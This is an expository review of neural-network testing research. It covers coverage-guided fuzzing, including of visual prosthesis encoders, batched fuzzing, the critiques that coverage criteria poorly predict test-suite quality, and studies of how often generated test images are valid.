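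The fuzzer shifts, rotates, scales, shears or blurs an image, changes its brightness or contrast, or adds noise. It makes ten mutated images from each seed it chooses. Its formula for choosing seeds comes from *DeepHunter* (2019), which reports that choosing diverse seeds matters more than choosing recent ones. The fuzzer needs only the encoder's outputs, not its weights or activations.

Downing and colleagues designed several coverage criteria, two of which did best. One divides each quantity that has a limit by that limit and sorts the result into K bins. For example, suppose the limit on total current on the retina is 6 milliamps and the bins are 0.5 wide. If the first test image produces 4.5 milliamps, its ratio is 4.5/6 = 0.75, which covers the bin from 0.5 to 1. A second image that produces 4.8 milliamps falls in the same bin and adds no coverage. A third that produces 7.2 milliamps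 has a ratio of 1.2 and covers a new bin, so the fuzzer keeps it and also records the violation. Where a limit applies to electrodes individually, the fuzzer keeps separate bins for each electrode. The other criterion sorts the raw outputs, such as each electrode's current, into bins without reference to the limits. Like L in TensorFuzz, K controls how often an input counts as new, from almost never with too few bins to almost always with too many.

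The team gave each strategy the same running time and scored it on the number of violations and their diversity. Diversity covers both how varied the images that cause violations are and how the violations differ across electrodes. The count alone is misleading because a strategy can raise it by finding many versions of much the same failure. A simple baseline did this by repeatedly making small changes to whichever seed had caused the most violations. On a scale that ran from 0 to 1 for the other strategies, it scored 1.60 for violations on the retinal encoder and 2.80 on the cortical one, but −0.78 and −0.94 for diversity.

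In the journal version, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) also compared the leading strategies after lowering individual limits by 10%, since some patients may tolerate less. The ranking did not change. These are the combined scores for violations and diversity with the lower charge limit.

| Strategy | Retinal | Cortical |
|---|---|---|
| Bins for closeness to the limits | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Bins for the raw outputs | 0.82 | 0.93 |
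| Best strategy without coverage | 0.49 (random images) | 0.91 (keep every mutated image) |
| Best neuron-coverage criterion | 0.32 | 0.41 |

On the retinal encoder, the better of the two new criteria scored twice as high as random images. On the cortical encoder, keeping every mutated image worked almost as well as either criterion, so most of the benefit there probably came from accumulating mutations. The comparison with neuron coverage is somewhat uneven because Downing and colleagues tuned their own criteria in short pilot runs but took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier work. Their diversity score is also higher when violations vary across electrodes, which is close to what their first criterion encourages.

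Fuzzing found inputs that made the retinal encoder produce physically impossible pulses. None of the 10,000 images in the ordinary test set did this, so a developer who tested only on those images might have concluded that the encoder never would. During fuzzing, the original encoder violated the pulse and charge limits more than 500,000 times in total. Because the search was guided, this figure is not an estimate of how often a patient's device would exceed a limit.

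The counts are more useful for comparing encoders under the same search. Penalising high frequencies during training reduced violations and improved the encoder's accuracy on validation data. Penalising both frequency and pulse duration reduced impossible pulses but increased charge violations. All three cortical encoders produced some violations. When the main one exceeded the charge limit of 20.4 nanocoulombs, it was most likely to produce its maximum of 21.76, about 7% over the limit.

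Doctors do not yet know how much harm each degree of excess would cause, and clinical devices typically have safeguards that reduce or block unsafe instructions before they reach the electrodes. The tests, which were run in simulation, therefore found faults in the encoders but did not show that patients would have been injured.

### Faster fuzzing in batches

Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once in little more time than one input takes. TensorFuzz runs the network this way, but mutates the inputs and checks their coverage in slower general-purpose code. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) put the whole fuzzing loop into batched operations. Each of their tests starts from an image and a permitted range for every pixel, and fails if the network's label changes. Their fuzzer uses gradients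 for about half of its mutations and random changes for the rest.

They compared it with their own program that handles one input at a time. They did not run TensorFuzz, which has not been maintained since 2019 and cannot easily read their test specifications. The batched figures below are for the version that sets a separate step size for each pixel.

| Images | Inputs per second, single | Inputs per second, batched | Failures, single | Failures, batched |
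|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

Batching made the fuzzer 5 to 40 times faster. The batched program found about four times as many failures as the single-input one on the first two image sets and 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet, even though it had one minute per batch and the single-input program had one minute per starting image.

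The failure counts are a poor measure of how widespread the network's errors are. At 430.7 inputs per second, the batched fuzzer would generate about 25,800 inputs in its one-minute run on TinyImageNet. It reported 25,274 failures, so about 98% of its inputs apparently failed, an average of roughly 127 for each of the 199 starting images. The fuzzer gives ten times as much weight to an input that caused a failure as to one that only added coverage. It therefore keeps returning to images that the network already gets wrong, much like the baseline in the prosthesis study, which found many similar violations. The number of starting images with at least one failure would be a better measure.

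Speed does not fully explain the difference either. By the same calculation, the single-input program generated about 130,000 inputs in 199 minutes, and only 13% of them failed. Zhang and Sui attribute the difference mainly to batching, but on TinyImageNet the slower program tried five times as many inputs and still found fewer failures. The two programs also chose mutation sizes differently, which may explain part of the difference.

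### Why exact checks suit fuzzing

The faster a fuzzer runs, the more its usefulness depends on the oracle. Suppose it tries a million inputs, three of which cause real failures, and the oracle wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The tester then has to investigate about 1,003 reports to find the three real failures. Trying ten million inputs gives about 30 real failures and 10,000 false alarms, so the proportion is no better, whereas with an exact oracle every report would be real.

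A guided search can make false alarms more common because it favours inputs that differ from those already tried, and an approximate rule is more likely to be wrong on unusual inputs. If the search also gives extra weight to flagged inputs, as Zhang and Sui's does, it will return to its false alarms and generate more of them.

Testing for NaN or for excess charge avoids this problem because the check is a simple calculation on the output. The validity of the input also matters much less. A prosthesis should stay within its charge limit for any camera image, so an image too blurred for anyone to recognise is still a fair test. A change of label is just as easy to detect, but it may be correct, as when a program classifies an upside-down 6 as a 9.

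Exact checks work only for failures that somebody can specify in advance, and these may be a small part of the failures that matter. An encoder that switched off every electrode would satisfy all four limits and leave its user unable to see. A language model can insult someone without using any word on a list.

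## Does neuron coverage predict a good test suite?

DeepXplore and DeepTest both use neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold, to guide their searches. Sun and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt this measure when they found that 25 random images activate nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier. Their result discouraged Odena and Goodfellow from using it. If 25 arbitrary images score almost as high as 10,000, a high score is weak evidence that a test suite is thorough.

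A higher threshold avoids this problem but leaves more neurons uncovered, and the tester doesn't know whether any realistic image could activate them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage on eight networks with 100 ordinary images each. Coverage averaged 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75.

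How much this matters depends on how the tester uses coverage. They might use it to guide a search towards failures, to rank test suites (sets of tests) by quality, or to show that testing has been sufficient. Evidence that coverage works for one of these uses does not show that it works for the others.

### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage stops rewarding a neuron once a single test has activated it. Ma and colleagues proposed more demanding criteria in *DeepGauge*. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections, S₁ⁿ to Sₖⁿ. The coverage of a test suite T is the share of all these sections that it reaches:

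$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \mathrm{out}(n, x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Each neuron has two boundary regions, one above the range of its outputs on the training data and one below. Boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the tests reach.

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 during training and k is 4, so each section is 0.5 wide. Test images that produce outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 reach two of the four sections. A fourth image with an output of 2.6 adds nothing to k-multisection coverage, but it reaches one of the neuron's two boundary regions. Ordinary images seldom do this. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) reports that in one network, with 1,500 sections per neuron, the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits reached 76.8% of the sections but only 2.2% of the boundary regions.

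Surprise coverage measures how far a test lies from the training data. It usually looks at one late layer, whose activations form the network's latent space. In the distance version, let x_a be the training image closest to test x among those that the network puts in the same class, and let x_b be the training image closest to x_a among those in other classes. With α for the activations, the surprise of x is

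$$\frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}.$$

If these distances are 3 and 4, the surprise is 0.75. The tester divides the range of scores from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets and measures the share that the tests reach. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, a single test scoring 0.75 falls in the second bucket and gives 25% coverage. Other versions replace the ratio with the density of training images around the test, or with a distance from the class average that allows for how the class normally varies.

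Because surprise is a single number, two very different images with the same score fall into the same bucket and count only once. A tester could in principle fill many buckets with increasingly blurry versions of one photograph.

Latent space class dispersion, an even simpler measure, is the average distance between a class's test images and the centre of its training images, averaged over the classes. It requires storing only one point per class, but it is not a proportion, and adding an ordinary image to a test suite can lower it.

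### Coverage and quality in 2,095 test suites

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage are also better in other respects. They needed many suites that differed in coverage, so they modified two standard algorithms for generating adversarial images. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change to an image that makes the network answer wrongly. Projected gradient descent maximizes the network's error while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

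The team added a regulariser, an extra term in the objective, that favours images which activate the neurons of a layer more evenly. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the search looks for the change δ to image x that minimises

$$c\,L(h(x+\delta), y) + \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta), U).$$

Here L is low when network h no longer gives the correct label y, and the second term is the largest change to any pixel. The constant c balances the two. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the activations in layer l are from uniform (U). If one of four neurons accounts for 70% of a layer's activation and the others for 10% each, D is about 0.45. D falls to about 0.05 if the shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and to zero if they are equal. A larger λ gives more weight to evenness. At a threshold of 0.2, the regulariser raised coverage by 17% of its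 original value on average.

The eight networks were four digit readers, two classifiers of small colour photographs and two steering networks, with between 478 and 563,210 neurons each. The team varied λ from 0 to 100,000, along with the layer and the attack settings, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. Keeping the size fixed rules out the possibility that coverage and failures correlate only because larger suites have more of both.

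Harel-Canada and colleagues then compared coverage with three measures of quality.

- Defect detection is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the steering networks, the team sorted the angles into 25 intervals of 2° and treated the intervals as classes.
- Naturalness has two measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate image classifier confidently recognises each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, so a lower value means more natural images.
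- Output impartiality is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. The team borrowed Pielou's evenness from ecology, which is −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C, where p_c is the share of answers in class c and C is the number of classes. It is 1 if a digit reader gives each digit equally often and 0 if it answers 8 every time.

Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 correlations between coverage and defect detection, and another 64 between coverage and impartiality. The two naturalness measures do not suit handwritten digits, so the team applied them only to the other four networks, which gives 64 more correlations in total.

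The hypothesis was that neuron coverage has a strong positive correlation (a coefficient of at least 0.7) with each kind of quality. This held in 2 of 64 cases for defect detection, 1 of 64 for naturalness and 3 of 64 for impartiality. The correlation was negative in 33, 44 and 21 cases respectively. The paper concludes that raising coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite.

Those totals compare only strong positive correlations with negative correlations of any size, which makes coverage look worse than it was. Counting the published positive and negative coefficients by the same standard gives a more mixed result. These counts include coefficients that were not statistically significant. Two of the negative totals are one lower than the paper's, probably because of rounding to zero.

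| | Higher coverage, better suite | of which strong | Higher coverage, worse suite | of which strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 22 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Naturalness | 20 | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| Impartiality | 39 | 3 | 20 | 2 |

The evidence against coverage is clearest for naturalness. In one pair of suites, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while the Fréchet distance rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the images in the second suite were visibly more distorted. For impartiality, most of the correlations support coverage, though weakly.

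The relationship between neuron coverage and defect detection is better described as unpredictable than as harmful. One photograph classifier had correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 under both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. A five-layer digit reader had a correlation of −0.52 at the same thresholds under projected gradient descent. A tester cannot know which of these a new network will resemble, so a suite's coverage gives little indication of how many failures it will expose.

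A separate experiment on digits suggests how increasing coverage can distort a test suite. The team took 30 images of each digit and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then labelled 45% of all the images as 8. An 8 activates more neurons on average than any other digit, so making other digits look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. The paper gives this suite an evenness of 0.26, which is inconsistent with the 45% figure, because evenness can't be lower than about 0.30 when one of ten classes has 45% of the labels. The skew towards 8 is large on either figure.

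Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and did not study causes. They do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn about using it as the objective of a search, since naively trying to increase it may sacrifice other qualities.

### Attack algorithms and fuzzers

The paper calls adversarial attacks analogous to fuzzing, but the two use coverage differently. A fuzzer mutates an input at random and uses coverage to decide whether to keep the result. Ten images that each activate a different tenth of the neurons together give full coverage. The regulariser instead pushes each image towards activating all neurons evenly, which few natural images do. Some of the unnaturalness may come from this rather than from high coverage itself.

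An attack follows gradients towards failures, so adding any other objective is likely to make it less effective. The average success rate fell from 65% to 53% to 35% as λ, the weight on the coverage objective, rose from 0 to 1 to 100,000. Coverage might help a random search more, because random search doesn't follow gradients.

Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated the analysis on suites made with the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest to check whether the result depended on their method. They found no strong positive correlations for DeepXplore and only one for DeepTest, which was between coverage and impartiality at a threshold of 0.5. This partly answers the objection, since DeepTest, much like a fuzzer, keeps images that raise coverage. But many of the driving scenes in these suites had turned completely white, and correlations over such images are little evidence about useful tests.

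*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 paper, had already offered an explanation for the earlier successes. It argues that adversarial images occur almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, so a search for failures will find them whether or not it also raises coverage. People then wrongly attribute the failures found to coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, because the tool found fewer disagreements with the coverage term switched on than without it.

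### Robustness and diversity as yardsticks

A test suite might also be good if it helps developers improve the network. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three algorithms and retrained it on each set of adversarial images, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They then calculated eight coverage criteria and two estimates of robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input.

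Their main analysis measured every network on the same standard test images. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with robustness, which they estimated as the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. Kendall's rank correlation was between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in nearly two thirds of pairs of networks. But the tests stayed the same, so coverage varied only because the networks differed. The result is a reason not to judge a network by its coverage, but it does not show which of two test suites is better.

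The retraining results address that question more directly. Dong and colleagues compared the coverage that each set of adversarial images added with the change in robustness after retraining. They found a negative correlation for the criterion that counts the most active neurons in each layer, and no correlation for the others. They point out that correcting a faulty line of code leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas retraining can change every weight and produce in effect a new network.

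*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues that compared coverage-driven methods with gradient-based attacks. It confirmed that the coverage-driven methods were less effective, both at finding failures and at making networks more robust through retraining. However, the two kinds of method found different failures, so a tester who wants a wide range of failures has some reason to run both.

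Other researchers have judged coverage criteria by whether they reward diversity. Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this when they introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. They assumed that certain test suites were more diverse than others and checked which criteria gave those suites higher scores. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that diversity and coverage are different, so the assumed order is not a reliable standard. A tester who wants diversity may find it simpler to measure it directly on the inputs, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) do in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. Their method requires no access to neurons.

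### Seven criteria inside one fuzzer

None of these studies settles whether coverage helps a fuzzer find failures. Vekariya and colleagues tested seven criteria and three ways of selecting seeds in a fuzzer based on DeepHunter. They used four image datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object. They ran each of the 84 combinations of criterion, selection method and dataset for 15,000 iterations. The seeds were all the test images that the network classified correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 per dataset, and the mutations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness.

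The seed-selection strategies differ in what they count.

- TensorFuzz's strategy, in the version tested here, draws one of six candidates at random. Five are the newest inputs in the pool, and the sixth comes from anywhere in it.
- DeepHunter's strategy favours inputs that it has mutated less often. An input's probability of selection starts high and falls in proportion to the number of times the fuzzer has mutated it, down to a fixed minimum. But every mutated image has its own count, so the descendants of one photograph can still take up much of the run.
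- Equalized Sampling, which Vekariya and colleagues propose, counts mutations for each original photograph and skips the photograph after 100.

On average, 77.58% of the seeds yielded at least one failure under Equalized Sampling, 64.61% under DeepHunter's strategy and 6.99% under TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's preference for recent inputs evidently keeps it working on a few seed photographs and the variants made from them. This is a serious drawback if different photographs expose different mistakes.

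The cap of 100 mutations per seed probably explains little of Equalized Sampling's advantage. If each iteration mutates one seed, a fuzzer could run 15,000 iterations within the cap using only about 150 seeds. The advantage more likely comes from the order in which the algorithm takes seeds from its queue. That would also explain why caps between 50 and 250 changed the share of seeds that produced failures by only about one percentage point. If each iteration mutates one seed, 15,000 iterations could also reach at most 62% of the 24,166 house-number seeds. Equalized Sampling got failures from 48.82% of them, so a longer run might have raised its score.

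The criteria differed greatly in cost. These are the mean run times across the four datasets for five of the seven.

| Criterion | Mean run time |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Surprise, density version | 148 minutes |
| Surprise, class-average version | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | about 19 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | about 52 hours |

K-multisection coverage has to track 1,500 sections per neuron, and a run on CIFAR-100 took six and a half days. The latent-space criteria are faster, partly because the fuzzer does not track which buckets earlier tests have reached. It keeps a mutated image if the image is more surprising, or further from its class centre, than the one it came from, so in practice it searches for increasingly unfamiliar images.

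Despite these differences, the criteria produced similar results. On CIFAR-100, the search that used k-multisection coverage reached 75.83% of the sections, while the one that used class dispersion reached 79.83%. If k-multisection coverage steered the search effectively, its search should at least have reached more sections than the other.

Retraining on the failures raised the networks' average accuracy on other fuzzed images from 2.82% to 80.36%, again with only small differences between criteria. The gain is this large partly because the fuzzer selected these images for making the original networks fail, so the starting accuracy was low. Average accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. This offers limited reassurance because those images were the seeds, so the retrained networks had learned from altered copies of them.

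The choice of seeds affected retraining much more than the choice of criterion did. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 84 points with Equalized Sampling, 77 with DeepHunter's strategy and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the failures from TensorFuzz's strategy also cut accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images by 43 points. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on the narrow set of photographs that the strategy used.

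The study includes no runs without coverage guidance and none with random seed selection, although the team cites DeepHunter's finding that random selection was less effective. Similar results from seven criteria could therefore mean that all seven guide the search equally well, or that the criterion hardly matters because the results come almost entirely from the mutations and the seed selection.

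The prosthesis experiments by Downing and colleagues did include searches without coverage. Neuron coverage did worse than the best of these, while criteria based on the encoder's outputs did much better on the retinal encoder. This suggests that coverage can guide a search when it measures something closely related to the failure, and that neuron activations are often not related closely enough. The criteria that take little compute are a sensible default for fuzzing an image classifier, but the first baseline to compare them with is a search that uses no coverage criterion.

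### Coverage as a stopping rule

Kim and colleagues list three properties a criterion needs before a tester can use it to decide when to stop: adding a test never lowers the score, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and it has a known maximum. NLC has none of these properties. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the neuron's outputs, so adding tests can lower it. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite exercises the neuron at more levels.

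Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and the score is 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce NLC by up to 10.42%.

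Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage meet all three conditions, but a high score does not show that testing has been sufficient. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture with both gives full neuron coverage, yet the network may never have been tested on a stop sign on an empty road. A network with n neurons has 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. For the 268-neuron digit reader in the DeepXplore experiments, that is more than 10^80, and an error may depend on any of them.

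Vekariya and colleagues stopped each run at 15,000 iterations because coverage had levelled off by then. A plateau is a reasonable sign that a particular search has little more to gain, but coverage may still be well below what is possible. On CIFAR-100, the search that used neuron coverage covered 74.92% of the k-multisection sections, and the search that used class dispersion covered almost five percentage points more with the same network, seeds and mutations.

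## How many generated images are valid tests?

Some of the failures that image generators report are faults in the test rather than in the network. When a generator reuses the seed's label for an altered image, the test is valid only if a person would still give the image that label.

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 5. The generator extends the lower curve a little further at each step, until the curve meets the vertical stroke and forms a loop. The generator then keeps thickening the lines.

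| Altered image | What people read | Network's answer | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap slightly narrower | 5 | 5 | Pass |
| Gap half closed | 5 | 6 | Real error |
| Gap closed | 6 | 6 | False alarm, because the label changed |
| Solid blot | Nothing | 8 | False alarm, because the image is invalid |

An oracle that compares each answer with the seed's label reports three failures, but only one is real. The image with the closed loop is valid, with a different correct label from the seed's. The blot is no longer a digit, so no answer would be right.

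*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the system's domain. An altered photograph of a dog can look unreal and still be valid if people can tell it shows a dog. Ordinary software can reject an invalid input, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a digit classifier has no such check and will label a picture of a shoe as some digit.

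False alarms make up a larger share of reported failures when the network is good. Suppose that altering 1,000 images changes the correct label of 50 without the tester knowing, and that the network classifies 99% of all the images correctly. It misclassifies about 10 of the other 950, and these are real errors. It also classifies nearly all of the 50 correctly, but the oracle reports each of those as a failure, so about five in six reported failures are false. Riccio and Tonella had found in earlier work that generated failures were more likely to be invalid for a high-quality network than for a poor one.

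### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. (They modified DeepXplore to look for errors in one network instead of disagreements between several.) DeepJanus changes a simplified model of the image, in this case the curves that make up a digit. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble a dataset.

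Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 of photographed house numbers (SVHN), always from the class "5". All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet pictures from the class "pizza". The team recruited 220 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two of them judged each image, either choosing a class or answering that the image did not belong to the domain. The team discarded images when the two disagreed about validity, which removed at most 7% of each tool's handwritten digits but between 24% and 32% of its house numbers.

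In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images to which people still gave the seed's label.

| Generator | What it changes | Digits: valid | Label kept | House numbers: valid | Label kept | ImageNet: valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepJanus | Model of the input | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |
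| Sinvad | Generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

A test is useful only if it is both valid and correctly labelled. Multiplying the rates of validity and correct labelling, and leaving out the discarded images, gives roughly 360 confirmed errors among the 500 misclassified digits and 115 among the 500 house numbers. For example, the assessors agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 house numbers were valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. The ImageNet figures are much less certain because they are based on only 20 images per tool, or 10 for Sinvad after the team removed disagreements.

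### Why the three methods fail differently

Changing pixels makes an image invalid when the total change is too large. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost entirely white or black. DLFuzz keeps its changes close to imperceptible, and people accepted nearly everything it produced. A faint change is also unlikely to turn one digit into another, so DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprising. The house-number images are small and blurred and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so some assessors may have misread images that DLFuzz had barely altered. But small pixel changes never take the search far from the seeds.

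A model of the input restricts the generator to changes that make sense in the domain. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws it, so it can bend a stroke but can't scatter noise across the background. This worked well for handwriting, but for house numbers the same model reduced a colour photograph to a black-and-white outline, and the results were poor. Riccio and Tonella found no suitable model for ImageNet, because no one has a short list of curves that describes an object such as a pizza.

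Generative models avoid the need to write such a model by learning one from data. The generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the vector, while Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generator's early layers. Because the generator has been trained to produce plausible digits, every image on a path from a 5 to a 6 may look plausible, even though the correct label changes along the way. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* moves each seed towards images of other classes, where predictions tend to be less stable. It therefore treats a changed prediction as a sign of instability rather than a definite error.

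A latent vector can also fall outside the region where the generator learned to produce images. Some of Sinvad's ImageNet images were patchworks of realistic textures that formed no recognisable object. Unlike Sinvad, Feature Perturbations keeps its values within the range observed during training, which Riccio and Tonella think probably explains the difference in their results.

### How a filter scores an image

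Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. The validators accepted 84% of the images, averaged over the three datasets. That average gives the 80 ImageNet pictures as much weight as the 500 digits. If every image counts equally, the figure is about 78%.

Both validators use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network reconstructs the image from it. The VAE learns from the same images as the classifier, so it should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a limit. Riccio and Tonella set this limit so that SelfOracle would reject about one in 10,000 ordinary images.

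Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, developed the method behind DAIV. Its decoder gives a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each pixel instead of a single value. The score is the probability of the actual pixels xᵢ under these distributions. If they are normal, its logarithm is

$$\ln p(x) = \sum_i \left[ -\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \ln\!\left(\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}\right) \right].$$

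Dola and colleagues set the threshold by scoring real digits and pictures of clothing, then choosing the value that best separated the two. This threshold rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures.

Separating digits from shirts is much easier than separating good tests from bad ones. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The background of every training digit is black, so the decoder might predict μ = 0 and σ = 0.05 there. Raising 400 background pixels of a 5 to 0.05, which a person would hardly notice, lowers the log score by 400 × 0.5 = 200. Closing the gap in the 5 to make a 6 might turn ten pixels from black to white in an area where strokes vary and σ is 0.3. This lowers the score by at most 10 × 5.6 = 56, and by less if the decoder reconstructs the closed loop correctly. If the threshold lies between these two scores, the filter would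 reject the readable 5 and accept the 6 that is still labeled 5.

Riccio and Tonella's results show much the same pattern. People judged 19 of the handwritten digits invalid, and both validators accepted all 19. DAIV also rejected 138 digits that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 60. Across the three datasets, people judged 95 images invalid. DAIV caught 40 of these, of which 30 were DeepJanus's house numbers and 10 were DeepXplore's. SelfOracle caught 29, all of them DeepJanus's house numbers. In exchange, DAIV rejected 216 valid images and SelfOracle 107. (The paper's tables disagree about how many of DLFuzz's digits the validators accepted, but the discrepancy is too small to alter this picture.)

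The paper describes the validators' 78% agreement with people as a good match. But a validator that accepted every image would have scored 88% by the same averaging, because most of the images were valid. The validators might be more useful with a generator that produces mostly invalid images. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, which was the more common problem in this study.

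### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues applied their filter to images generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that constructs inputs to satisfy a coverage criterion. They ran the tools on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. The filter rejected an average of 42% of the generated images, including every image from DeepConcolic.

The rejected images still raised coverage. On a digit-reading network with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid images activated 36 neurons and its first 100 invalid images activated 35, but the two sets together activated 42. Across all the networks, tools and criteria, invalid images gave at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. An invalid input to ordinary software mostly exercises error-handling code, whereas a network sends every input through the same neurons. A tester who keeps whatever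 raises coverage may therefore well collect invalid images.

The 42% depends heavily on which model scores the images, and it is not the share that a person would find unreadable. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the filter rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits. The VAE had rejected from under 1% to 46% of them, depending on the network under test. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted all of the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed.

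Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, to favor misclassified images that resemble the training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as DeepXplore alone. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which images were valid, so human judges might have found a smaller improvement.

### Rare images and unfamiliar images

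A low score means the training set contains few similar images. The image may be nonsense, or it may show something real but rare, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Classifiers are also more likely to make mistakes where they had little training data, so the filter tends to discard the most informative tests. Suppose one road sign in 100,000 is half covered in snow. A filter that rejects the least familiar one in 10,000 could reject every such sign and still meet its target for false alarms.

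Dola and colleagues suggest also running the filter in the finished product, so that the system returns an error for any input the filter rejects. Testers would then have good reason to ignore rejected images when testing the classifier, although they would have to test the filter separately. This approach works better for a system that can hand difficult cases to a person than for a moving car, which has to respond to the snowy sign.

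Generative models sometimes give higher scores to images from a different dataset than to images from the one they were trained on. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. Dola and colleagues chose their datasets carefully for this reason.

People can correct some of these errors without checking every image. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that combines active learning with several measures of how images differ. In active learning, the program selects examples for people to label and learns from their answers. The validator's average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than that of the other methods tested.

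### Validity, diversity and failures in newer generators

A more capable generative model can produce fewer invalid tests. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and Stable Diffusion, using the same search for each. A GAN is trained to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt.

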